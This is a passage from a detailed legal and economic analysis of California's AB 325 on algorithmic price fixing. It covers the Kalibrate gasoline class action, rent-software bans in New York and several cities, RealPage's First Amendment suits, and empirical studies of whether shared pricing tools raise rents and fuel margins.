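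If the franchisees accepted these terms willingly, a plaintiff could instead argue that the franchise contracts fix prices. *Mailand v. Burckle*, the California Supreme Court's 1978 decision on price fixing, also involved a gas station franchise. But that claim would concern each franchisor's control of its own stations, and would not show that Marathon had agreed on anything with Circle K.

### Gasoline sold before 2026

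The proposed class period began exactly four years before the drivers sued, the Cartwright Act's time limit for damages claims. AB 325 had been in force for less than six of those 48 months. Economides tries to cover the earlier period by quoting a sentence that calls the law "declaratory of existing law", but legislators had deleted that sentence before passing the bill.

The suit can still cover sales from 2022 to 2025 under the Act's older provisions, which Economides also cites. Losing section 16729(a) for those years would make little difference, because the drivers would have to prove an agreement for either period. If they prove one, they can recover for both periods, but otherwise the 2026 claim would fail even under AB 325.

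The retailers signed their contracts before January 1, 2026, but that should not matter for sales on or after that date. Section 16729(a) covers the use of an algorithm, and a retailer that still lets the software set its prices is using one.

Soon after the drivers sued, Walmart said it was reviewing the complaint and would respond in court, according to an *Inc.* article that the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reposted. BP declined to comment. The case appears to have had no reported ruling by early December 2026.

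### The Canadian investigation and other gasoline cases

Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) obtained a court order in July 2024 requiring Kalibrate to produce records for an investigation already under way. The bureau is examining whether Kalibrate's pricing guidance, and the information it gives gas stations about their competitors, harm competition. The bureau said it had not concluded that there was any wrongdoing, and it still listed the investigation as ongoing in May 2026.

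Economides overstates what this shows. He attributes the investigation to Canada's Department of Justice and writes that an official "found" that Kalibrate collects competitively sensitive information. The official wrote only that the head of the bureau had "reason to believe" this, in a sworn statement supporting the request for records. An agency makes such a request because it does not yet have the evidence. Even so, the statement suggests where the drivers should look for evidence, because it describes the same combination of confidential data and pricing advice that they allege.

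In November 2025 the bureau closed its investigation of RealPage and Yardi because too few Canadian landlords used such pricing software for its use to harm competition substantially. Kalibrate could make the same argument about towns where the defendants own only a quarter of the stations.

In a 2026 letter, the Justice Department and the FTC urged state attorneys general to investigate gasoline retailers for possible antitrust violations and price gouging, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ, FTC Call on State Attorneys General to Investigate High Gas Prices* (2026). Marathon faces another class action, which drivers filed in November 2025 against five refiners. It alleges that the refiners exaggerated the cost of complying with a state fuel standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Californians Allege Oil Refiners Illegally Boosted Gas Prices* (2025).

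California filed its own gasoline case on December 1, 2026, against subsidiaries of Berkshire Hathaway, including the truck stop company Pilot. The case concerns trading in the wholesale market in 2023, not pricing software. The state says this trading pushed Southern California prices as much as $1.87 a gallon above the national benchmark, according to FleetOwner's *California sues Pilot Travel Centers over alleged gasoline price manipulation* (2026). Reyes-Velarde (2026), in *Gas market manipulation cost Californians millions, state lawsuit alleges*, calls the lawsuit the first big case for the state's fuel watchdog and reports that Pilot denies wrongdoing.

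## Bans on rent-setting software in New York and in cities

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a ban on rent-setting software on October 16, 2025, ten days after Newsom signed AB 325. Multifamily Dive reported that it was the first such state ban. San Francisco, Berkeley, San Diego and Santa Ana have their own. Under this newer kind of law, a tenant may need to prove only that a landlord used a prohibited tool, whereas the drivers suing Kalibrate must prove that fuel retailers had an agreement. Unlike AB 325, which covers every industry, these bans cover only housing. SB 52, which failed, would have brought a similar ban to all of California.

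### New York's statute

A1417B, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), added section 340-b to the state's antitrust law, the Donnelly Act. The section took effect on December 15, 2025, according to *Algorithmic Pricing* (Rosen, 2025). It covers anyone who owns or manages even one rental apartment in the state.

The ban applies to software that performs a "coordinating function". To meet that definition, the software must collect rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners or managers, process that information by computer, which includes using it to train an algorithm, and recommend rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord. The ban does not cover a tool that uses only the landlord's own records. It also does not cover a tool that charts the neighbors' rents without recommending anything, although such a tool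 might fall within AB 325's broader phrase "otherwise influence". The legislature also exempted products that calculate legal limits for rent-regulated and affordable housing.

Section 340-b does not distinguish between public and nonpublic data. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) reads it to cover both, and points out that one of the bill's sponsors conceded that small landlords might break the law by asking ChatGPT to analyze rents posted online. A landlord could answer that the law covers only software that collects data "from" owners or managers, and that a program reading a listings website collects it from the website. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) quotes the same phrase when it discusses public data. But the landlord's answer is not very strong, because the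 owners posted those rents and the legislature could have added the word "nonpublic".

The clause on landlords makes it "an unlawful agreement" to set rents based on such a tool's recommendations. A landlord acting alone can violate it, because the legislature declared that following the recommendation counts as an agreement. By contrast, a plaintiff suing under AB 325's section 16729(a) would have to prove an actual agreement.

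A separate clause prohibits vendors from facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete, "including by operating or licensing" software that performs the coordinating function for them. Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* describes this as barring a third party from doing what competing landlords could not do directly. If the clause also covers software that uses public data, it goes further than that, because competing landlords may lawfully read one another's advertisements.

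Both clauses apply only to someone who acts "knowingly or with reckless disregard". The legislature did not specify what a landlord must know, but the most sensible reading is that the landlord must know that the software performs the coordinating function, or ignore an obvious risk that it does. A landlord whose vendor advertises that it draws on 5,000 nearby apartments could hardly deny knowing. But a landlord would have a good defense if the vendor had assured it that the tool used only the landlord's own records, even if the assurance was false. A careless landlord is less likely to be liable under this test than under the "should have known" test in some drafts of AB 325.

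### The city ordinances

San Francisco's ordinance took effect in October 2024. It prohibits landlords from using algorithmic devices that process nonpublic competitor data to advise on rents or occupancy, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). Tenants may sue for damages, a court order and civil penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Each month of use in each apartment may count as a separate violation.

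Those penalties can far exceed a tenant's loss. If a tool adds $50 a month to the rent for a year, a tenant who proves a Cartwright Act claim can recover three times the $600 loss, or $1,800. Under San Francisco's ordinance, the maximum penalty is $12,000 for the same apartment and $1.2 million for a building of 100 apartments. Because the ordinance prohibits using the tool, a tenant could probably seek the penalty without showing that it had raised the rent.

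San Diego's ordinance, in force since June 2025, is similar. In April 2026, Santa Ana banned specified kinds of automated rent fixing, and tenants can also enforce the ban.

Berkeley's original ordinance had a broader definition. JD Supra's *RealPage Opens New Front in Algorithmic Pricing Challenges* quotes the ordinance, which banned using a "coordinated pricing algorithm" that recommends rents or occupancy levels, or selling one to landlords. The term covered any process that used data to recommend or predict a price "in direct or indirect coordination with one or more competitors". It expressly included software with algorithms based on competitor data, which suggests that the city regarded sharing such software as a form of coordination, though a landlord could argue that coordination means an agreement.

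The city's stated reasons for the ban support that reading. In findings accompanying the July 2025 amendments to the ordinance, the City of Berkeley (2025) said that antitrust suits might take years and that it wanted to give tenants immediate relief. It also wanted to put landlords who used the software on an equal footing with those who did not. The ordinance took effect in January 2026.

The table compares these laws with AB 325. It includes Philadelphia's ordinance, which Ballard Spahr (2025) describes as a ban on software that collects nonpublic data from landlords and recommends rents.

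| Law | Sector | Data covered | Must a plaintiff prove an agreement? | Who may sue | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 325 | All | Any competitor data | Yes, or coercion | Injured parties and public prosecutors | Triple damages; possible criminal charges |
| New York | Rental housing | Other landlords' data, apparently including public data | No, for the landlord clause | Attorney General; section 340-b does not mention tenants | Donnelly Act civil and criminal penalties |
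| San Francisco | Rental housing | Nonpublic | No | Tenants | Damages; up to $1,000 per apartment per month |
| Berkeley | Rental housing | Competitor data (original text) | Probably not | Private parties | Up to $1,000 per violation |
| San Diego | Rental housing | Nonpublic | No | Tenants | Damages; up to $1,000 per property per month |
| Philadelphia | Rental housing | Nonpublic | Probably not | The city and private parties | Triple damages, or $2,000 per violation |

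Seattle allows penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. Portland, Oregon, lets tenants whose landlord owns 16 or more apartments claim triple damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Tenants began suing under these laws in the summer of 2026. One sued Greystar under San Francisco's ordinance over the company's alleged use of RealPage and Yardi, and another sued the landlord UDR in San Diego. Tenants in Seattle and Philadelphia filed similar suits, and the city of Providence, Rhode Island, brought a case over a single building. Morgan Lewis notes that the new suits draw heavily on facts that came out in the RealPage litigation.

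These cases are simpler than the earlier ones, but tenants can still lose them. A subscription does not prove that a landlord used the prohibited feature in every building throughout the period. In San Francisco, a landlord that used Revenue IQ could cite Judge Markman's finding that the software did not use one landlord's confidential data to set another's rents. Greystar might also argue that the Tennessee class settlement, which covers people who rented as late as November 2025, already resolved some of the San Francisco claims. Whether it did would depend on the wording of the release.

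### RealPage's suit against Berkeley

RealPage sued Berkeley in April 2025, before the ordinance took effect. It claimed that the ban violated the First Amendment by regulating speech according to its content. Under this argument, a program may recommend a rent of $2,550 to a landlord, just as a consultant may.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco was not persuaded at a hearing on April 16. Miller (2025), in *RealPage fails to convince US judge*, reported that the First Amendment does not protect the software if landlords use it to facilitate price fixing. No court had decided whether they did. Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025) reported that Corley wanted to know more about the product and declined to block the ordinance.

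Berkeley then agreed not to enforce the ordinance for the time being. *Stay Of AI Rent Pricing Rule Eliminates Need For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that Corley therefore saw no need for an emergency order. RealPage dropped the case "with prejudice" on January 14, 2026, which means it cannot bring the same claims against Berkeley again. Corley never made a final ruling on whether the ordinance was constitutional, and another vendor or a landlord could still raise the question.

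### RealPage v. James

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, on November 26, 2025. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) predicted that the outcome could affect bans on rent-setting software elsewhere.

RealPage's main argument was that New York had banned advice, since a landlord could still set any rent it liked but could not set one because a program had analyzed the market and recommended it. The company relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 U.S. Supreme Court decision that treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down Vermont's limits on using pharmacy records to market drugs. It asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. RealPage argued that New York could not meet this standard because it could have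 written a law against "actual price collusion" or enforced its existing laws.

The company also denied that its software helped landlords collude. Its lawyers wrote that customers never see one another's data, that landlords use the software for only a very small fraction of New York apartments, and that James's office had investigated it and taken no action. The market-share point is the strongest, if correct, because a tool that few landlords use can hardly control rents across a city. The closed investigation is weaker evidence, since an agency may drop a case for many reasons.

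James replied that the law regulates business conduct. She warned that the suit could weaken antitrust enforcement and long-standing limits on commercial speech (May, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*, 2026). In a later filing, she argued that landlords who use the recommendations create a hub-and-spoke arrangement (summarized in MLex, *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge*, 2026). RealPage answered that the state could not avoid the First Amendment by using an "antitrust" label (Vickers, *RealPage says 'antitrust' label can't block NY rent-setting law challenge*, 2026).

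James was right that price fixing does not become protected speech just because competitors use words to do it, for example by telephone. But a hub-and-spoke conspiracy requires an understanding among the competitors, and New York's landlord clause does not. A landlord who follows a recommendation based on public listings, without knowing or caring who else uses the tool, has not conspired with anyone. RealPage's argument is strongest in that case and weaker for a tool that pools confidential rents, the practice that prompted these laws.

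On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court in Manhattan blocked enforcement of the landlord clause while the case continues. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she held the recommendations to be commercial speech even though software generates them. Commercial speech receives intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between a law and its goals. RealPage had wanted a stricter test, but Caproni found that the clause would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

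The injunction covers only part of the law. The vendor clause appears to remain in force, but it may be harder to enforce alone. The clause prohibits facilitating an agreement among landlords, and without the landlord clause, the state may have to prove that such an agreement existed.

James has asked Caproni to reconsider and lift the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes the request. As of early December 2026, Caproni does not appear to have ruled on it.

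Caproni's decision does not bind judges in California, and San Francisco could distinguish its ordinance from New York's statute. A ban limited to nonpublic competitor data is better tailored to preventing collusion because landlords can still get advice based on advertised rents. Berkeley would have more trouble defending its ordinance if it still covers public data.

New York has had more success defending a different pricing law, which requires some businesses to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. That law survived a First Amendment challenge by the National Retail Federation, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*. A disclosure requirement is easier to defend than a ban because it doesn't stop anyone from giving or taking advice.

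### Free speech and AB 325

Nobody appears to have challenged AB 325 in court. RealPage's argument would be much weaker against it, because section 16729(a) is close to the alternative RealPage said New York should have chosen. A vendor may recommend any price to any number of California landlords, using public or nonpublic data, as long as the recommendation isn't part of an unlawful agreement.

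The coercion clause is also fairly safe from a First Amendment defense. The government may prohibit a vendor from threatening to punish a customer who rejects a price, even though a threat is speech. Such a defense would be more plausible if a court treated persistent persuasion as coercion. Under *Kolling*, a supplier may already suggest prices and argue for them, and a court could avoid the problem by reading the clause the same way.

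A vendor's best argument might be that section 16756.1 could lead some vendors to stop giving lawful advice, because its easier pleading standard exposes them to expensive suits whenever their customers' prices rise together. Courts worry about laws that discourage protected speech. But the section does not single out advice, and the plaintiff must still prove an agreement to win. The data ban in the January 2025 draft would have been easier to challenge.

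### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have so far posed little threat to AB 325. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to show that AB 325 conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. Federal antitrust law is unlikely to conflict with it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *California v. ARC America* (1989) that states may let buyers recover damages that federal antitrust law denies them.

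A new act of Congress could change this, depending on its wording. The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 exempted general laws that treat AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. AB 325 would have a good claim to such an exemption, because its definition covers a printed worksheet as well as software, and its pleading rule does not mention technology. New York's statute and San Francisco's ordinance single out computerized tools, so they would be less likely to qualify.

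### Landlords in California cities with their own bans

A landlord in San Francisco, Berkeley, San Diego or Santa Ana must comply with both AB 325 and the city's ordinance. AB 325 does not expressly override local bans, and a landlord can obey both laws by not using the tool the city bans. Morgan Lewis suggests that landlords consider whether a city had the authority to pass its ordinance and whether the penalties are excessive, but the ordinance applies until a court accepts such an argument.

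In San Francisco and San Diego, landlords' main additional duty is to avoid recommendations based on competitors' nonpublic data. This duty applies even if a landlord has no understanding with its rivals or often overrides the software. Switching to RealPage's changed product may not be enough, because the company may still train its models on other landlords' year-old leases, and a tenant could argue that the resulting recommendations are based on nonpublic data. Morgan Lewis warns that a product that satisfies a federal settlement may still need a separate check against each city's definitions.

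Berkeley's ban may cover tools that use public data, so landlords there need to check the amended definition before using any tool that draws on competitors' rents. Landlords in Santa Ana need to compare any such tool with the specific practices their ordinance prohibits.

Many of these bans also apply to software that a landlord bought before the bans took effect. A San Diego landlord that left a prohibited feature on from July through September 2025 could owe penalties for those three months at each affected property, even if the vendor removed the feature in October. The landlord therefore needs to know when each building stopped using the feature, as well as when the contract changed.

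## Evidence on whether shared pricing tools raise prices

Pricing software can raise prices without weakening competition. For example, a landlord who learns from it that demand is growing will charge more, as a well-informed landlord would without the software. Economists have to separate this effect from coordination, in which prices rise because competitors have stopped undercutting one another. The most detailed studies cover American apartments and German gas stations. In both markets, users of the software charged more or earned higher margins where more of their competitors also used it, as would be expected if they were coordinating. But neither study shows that the users had an agreement, and AB 325 applies only where there is an agreement or coercion.

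### Apartment rents in recession and recovery

UC Berkeley's *Key Findings*, a summary of a study comparing rents in buildings with and without RealPage software, reports that use of the software predicts higher rents but that it is unclear whether coordination is the reason.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tracked the asking rents and occupancy of apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas once a year from 2005 to 2019. The data covered about 37,000 buildings by the final year. They used archived conference websites, press releases and social media to work out who used pricing software. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings, with a third of the apartments, used it. Nearly all of these buildings used YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), both of which RealPage owned by then.

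If the software only helps landlords respond to demand, users should cut rents faster than other landlords in a recession and fill more apartments. If it maximizes the users' combined profit, they should charge more and leave more apartments empty, even in a recession. A boom is a poor test of which explanation is right because both predict the same thing.

| Comparison | Better response to demand | Coordination |
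|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and higher occupancy | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy |
| Users with many or few other users nearby | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | More users nearby means higher rents and lower occupancy |

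From 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software charged lower rents and had higher occupancy than non-users with buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. During the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies than non-users. This is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive to demand, which helped tenants in the recession and cost them money afterwards. AB 325 does not cover this effect, even when it makes rents rise faster, because each landlord can respond to demand independently.

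The comparison between neighborhoods pointed to coordination. Users of either program charged more and had lower occupancy where more of the surrounding buildings used the same program. The number of buildings using the other program made no detectable difference. Strong local demand is an unlikely explanation, because it should have filled apartments as well as raised rents. Higher costs could explain the pattern, though, since landlords whose costs rise usually charge more and rent fewer apartments.

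To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of renters' choices in ten cities, including Los Angeles and San Diego. They calculated what each building's costs must have been if its owner maximized its own profit, and if all users of the same program maximized their joint profit. A building's real costs should not depend on how closely rival buildings resemble it, though its profit margin does. The better explanation is therefore the one that implies costs less related to such features of the competition.

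For 2009 to 2017, the test favored joint profit maximization among YieldStar's users and, separately, among LRO's. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the merged company's users in 2018 and 2019, the statistic for full coordination was 1.48, below the threshold, perhaps because RealPage had kept the two products separate.

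According to the Justice Department, LRO did not need the same type and quantity of nonpublic competitor data as YieldStar. If LRO's users still priced as though they were maximizing joint profit, pooled confidential data, the usual explanation for the harm, may not have been the main cause. That would support covering public data too, as AB 325 does. The LRO result could also mean that the test detects something other than coordination.

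Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" only to mean that rents fit a model of joint profit maximization. They had no access to the software's code and acknowledge that such rents could arise by accident, for example if the software underestimates how readily tenants will leave and therefore recommends rents that are too high. Their test therefore cannot prove an agreement under section 16729(a). They suggest that a positive result could help justify an investigation or serve as a plus factor, which seems reasonable.

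Pooled data could also change rents without collusion, by making every landlord better informed. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish this effect from collusion. The method identifies every level of cost consistent with competition, whatever the landlords knew about the market. It would help a court decide whether landlords had stopped competing, because rents that no plausible cost could explain would point to collusion.

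### Is the cost $25 or $70 a month?

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of affected apartments in 2019, up from about $14 in 2009. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although they give the annual figure as $1.5 billion. If RealPage had coordinated the users of both products, the average would have been about $53 a month.

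The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* put the cost at $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and at $3.8 billion for 2023.

The method in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) starts with the elasticity of demand, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses when it raises the rent by 1 percent. The council uses 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together, since tenants can leave one building more easily than they can give up apartments. Both figures come from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. For landlords who share a program, the council uses a value between the two, based on their share of the market.

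Suppose one program covers 20 percent of the apartments in a city, and the average rent is $1,800. The group's elasticity is then 4.79 − 0.20 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.22. A landlord that maximizes profit sets its rent so that

(rent − cost) / rent = 1 / elasticity

With an elasticity of 4.22, a rent of $1,800 implies that the landlord's cost is about $1,373. A landlord with the same cost and an elasticity of 4.79 would charge about $1,736. Coordination therefore adds an estimated $64 or so a month to the rent.

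The council's $64 estimate shows roughly how much full coordination would cost if its assumptions are right. The council openly assumed that rents reflected coordination, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's test as support, so the estimate is not further evidence that coordination took place. The calculation would give $64 even if every landlord in the city had ignored the software.

The result also depends heavily on the elasticities. Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 draft revises them to 3.26 and 1.30, which would raise the figure for the invented city to about $109. Yet their own estimate, from a detailed model of individual buildings, is only $25. It is low partly because 79 percent of the tenants who leave a building in their data move to housing outside the data. A landlord gains little from a rival's cooperation if few of its departing tenants would move to that rival.

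The $25 figure is the better estimate, at least for 2019, because it comes from data on rents and occupancy in individual buildings, while the council had only one average rent for each metropolitan area. Both estimates leave out landlords who don't use the software but raise their rents because users have raised theirs, which is legal if they act on their own.

The average also shows little about who pays the increases. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), a study of U.S. metropolitan areas, suggests that they fall disproportionately on minority renters. This conclusion holds only if the software caused the increases.

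### Why the effect on rents might be small

Doane, Froeb and two colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords have little to gain from coordinating. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The paper starts from Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, which it puts at about 1.5 percent of rent, and notes that cartels typically overcharge by 10 percent or more.

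Their main explanation is that apartment buildings are usually almost full. Average occupancy in the United States was 94.3 percent in February 2026, so a building with 100 apartments had about six empty ones. If a nearby landlord raises its rent and ten of its tenants want to move to that building, at least four will have to look elsewhere. The nearby landlord can therefore raise its rent with less fear of losing tenants to the building, and an agreement between the two would add little to rents.

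This is a good explanation of why the effect might be small, but it does not show that there was no effect. The comparison with cartels is also uneven, because the software covered about a third of the apartments in Calder-Wang and Kim's data and was divided mainly between two programs. A cartel with that small a share of its market would also struggle to overcharge by 10 percent.

Doane and colleagues also argue that shared occupancy data can lower rents. A landlord who sees that a rival has many vacancies may cut rent to compete, instead of charging a rent suited to average conditions. Better forecasts should also help tenants, because a landlord who is more certain about next month's demand has less reason to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a better offer.

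If these arguments are right, rents should be lower and occupancy higher where more landlords share the software, but Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and lower occupancy. The first argument also works only if each landlord uses the data to compete, because software that maximized joint profit could use the same data to prevent the rent cut.

RealPage's federal settlement, which limits the use of recent data, should provide a better test. Doane and colleagues think the limits will remove a source of competition, which would tend to raise rents and lower occupancy. If the software had been coordinating rents, the limits should instead lower rents and raise occupancy.

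The estimates described here cannot settle this, since Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019 and the council's estimate is for 2023. RealPage had until about late May 2026 to change most features, and many tenants with one-year leases have not renewed since then. San Francisco's ban dates from October 2024, so researchers can study it over a longer period. But they will need to compare the city with similar ones that have no ban to separate the ban's effect from other changes in the local economy.

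### German gas stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The German government collects and publishes stations' prices, so the researchers could see nearly every price change. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from changes in the stations' prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title.

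The researchers looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

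Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as having more ambitious managers. The researchers therefore relied on adoption across each station's brand. A brand's decision to support the software is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

They estimated that the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by about 15 percent on average. Margins did not rise at stations with no local rival. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Margins in those markets were almost 40 percent higher than in markets where no station had adopted it.

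Better forecasting does not easily explain this pattern. A station without rivals should also profit from knowing more about its customers, and a station that adopts the software before its rival should profit immediately, but neither seems to have happened.

Coordination fits better because the software responds quickly. Once every station in a market had adopted it, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. If a manager checks the sign across the road twice a day, a rival that cuts its price may win extra customers for hours. But if software matches the cut within minutes, the rival gains almost nothing and soon stops cutting prices. When only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting its slower neighbor, which may be why margins rose only when every station had it.

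The researchers could not tell whether rivals had bought the same program. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies outside vendors of pricing software, writes that German stations widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems, but wide adoption does not show which stations in a given town shared it. If rivals used unrelated programs, those programs would probably fall outside AB 325's definition.

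Clark and Ershov describe the coordination as tacit, meaning it developed without communication between competitors, and they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the stations or vendors. The same conduct would probably be lawful in California, even though it raised margins by more than any estimated increase in rents.

### The 6-cent estimate in the Kalibrate complaint

Economides used this study to extrapolate the alleged overcharges of 6 cents a gallon on average and at most 30 cents, or 4.5 percent. He cites its findings that margins rose by 15 percent on average and by 38 percent when two competing stations both adopted algorithmic pricing.

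He cannot have reached both overcharge figures by applying those percentages to the same California margin. If 15 percent of the margin is 6 cents, the margin is 40 cents, and 38 percent of that is about 15 cents, half of his upper estimate. He may have used the price effect reported in the study instead.

Economides also says that the German stations' software included Kalibrate's. The researchers did not observe which software each station used, so the study cannot show what Kalibrate's software did. The study also gives little support to his allegation that stations use the software to raise prices together, because German stations became quicker to match price cuts but no more likely to respond to increases.

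The German figures changed as the study developed. An early working paper by Assad gave increases of 9 percent on average and 28 percent where there were two stations and both adopted a pricing algorithm. Doane and colleagues still use the 28 percent figure. The main result held, but the change is a reason not to treat any one percentage as exact.

### Can a vendor raise prices without an agreement?

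Joseph Harrington has modeled vendors that sell pricing software to competitors, and these vendors can harm buyers even without coordinating prices. A simple example has one seller with no costs. At a price of *p*, it sells 60 − *p* units in a slow week and 100 − *p* in a busy one. If it must charge the same price every week, its most profitable price is 40, and it sells 80 units over the two weeks. Software that recognizes each kind of week will recommend 30 in the slow one and 50 in the busy one. The seller still sells 80 units, but buyers now pay an average of 42.50 because more of them buy when the price is high.

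Harrington found a similar effect in a 2022 model of a vendor that sells pricing software to competing firms. The software tied prices more closely to demand and left the firms' customers worse off, although it did not weaken competition. AB 325 does not cover this harm, because each firm would want the software even if no competitor had it.

According to Calder-Wang and Kim, he also argued that a vendor should prefer to recommend competitive prices rather than coordinated ones, because high recommendations could deter sellers from buying its software. In the two-seller market, a seller that accepted a recommended price of 40 would lose out to a rival that undercut it, so neither seller would want to be the only one using software that recommended that price.

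A court could use the same reasoning to look for an agreement. If a vendor's software recommends prices that make sense only when competitors follow its recommendations too, customers who keep paying for it probably expect their competitors to do so. That expectation makes an agreement more likely, but it is not itself an agreement.

Calder-Wang and Kim point out a weakness in the argument. Coordinated prices would bring in more money as more landlords joined, so a vendor could keep its customers by showing them that their profits had grown. Customers may also stay because changing software is disruptive. RealPage reported a customer renewal rate of about 96.5 percent in 2019, which could reflect satisfaction with either coordinated rents or good forecasts, or reluctance to switch.

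The software's code may provide better evidence. A program that maximizes one building's profit should use that building's elasticity, which was 4.79 in the council's calculation, while one that maximizes the profit of all its users should use the group's, which was 4.22 in the invented city. RealPage's public documents do not show which elasticity its software used, according to Calder-Wang and Kim, but an expert with access to the code might be able to tell.

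Code that maximized joint profit would not by itself prove a violation of AB 325. If the vendor chose that design and told nobody, its customers might be following the recommendations without any understanding among themselves. The vendor could then raise prices across a market without violating AB 325, as long as it coerced no one and its contracts with customers were lawful.

*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) argues that shared advice on strategic business decisions other than price could also lead to collusion, in ways that are harder to see than prices rising together. AB 325 could apply to an agreement to follow such advice from a vendor if the advice concerned a commercial term, such as output.

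### Algorithms that learn high prices on their own

Much of the concern about learning algorithms goes back to simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, published in 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simple market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running score for each price it could charge in each situation. After each round it updates the score for the price it chose:

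new score = (1 − *a*) × old score + *a* × (profit + *d* × best score available next)

Here *a* sets how quickly the program learns, and *d* sets the weight it gives future profit. Nobody told the programs to cooperate or gave them a way to communicate. They still learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them.

The punishment need not last long, because in the two-seller market a seller would lose more from two weeks at the competitive price than it had gained from one week of undercutting.

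Language models can reach high prices without this long process of trial and error. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran experiments in which pricing agents built on large language models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

Other researchers doubt that this would happen often in real markets. Doane and colleagues cite work by Arnoud den Boer and co-authors on Q-learning and by Jussi Keppo and co-authors on AI agents. They conclude from this work that coordination requires unusually similar programs that interact much faster than most businesses change prices. Modest differences in the firms' patience, data or software can also break the coordination. The objection about speed is weaker for German gas stations, where prices already changed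 several times a day.

Programs can also reach high prices by mistake. Calder-Wang and Kim mention the case of sellers whose price experiments happen to coincide. In the two-seller market, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses 2 units if its rival does nothing, but only 1 unit if the rival raises its price at the same time. A program that learned only from simultaneous increases would estimate that its customers were half as sensitive to price as they are. It would calculate a best price of 40, the price the two sellers would choose together, although it had no strategy for punishing its rival and possibly no information that a rival existed.

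Calder-Wang and Kim cite two studies which found that pricing programs can lead to higher prices even if they don't learn and only follow simple repricing rules, in which a seller's price automatically follows a rival's. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that the algorithms vendors call price-matching often use "tit-for-tat", a strategy of copying a rival's last move. A seller whose rival uses tit-for-tat knows that the rival will respond to any price cut with one of its own.

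Coordination between algorithms can occasionally help buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models sellers whose programs set prices and bid for advertising. When shoppers find searching difficult, the programs learn to bid less for advertising, and the savings can lower prices. Market data were consistent with the model: prices were lower where searching was difficult and pricing algorithms were widely used.

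AB 325 does not cover competitors whose separate programs learn to charge high prices without an agreement or coercion. Two shops that give the same chatbot a list of competitors' prices and ask it for a price might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would have no agreement with each other.

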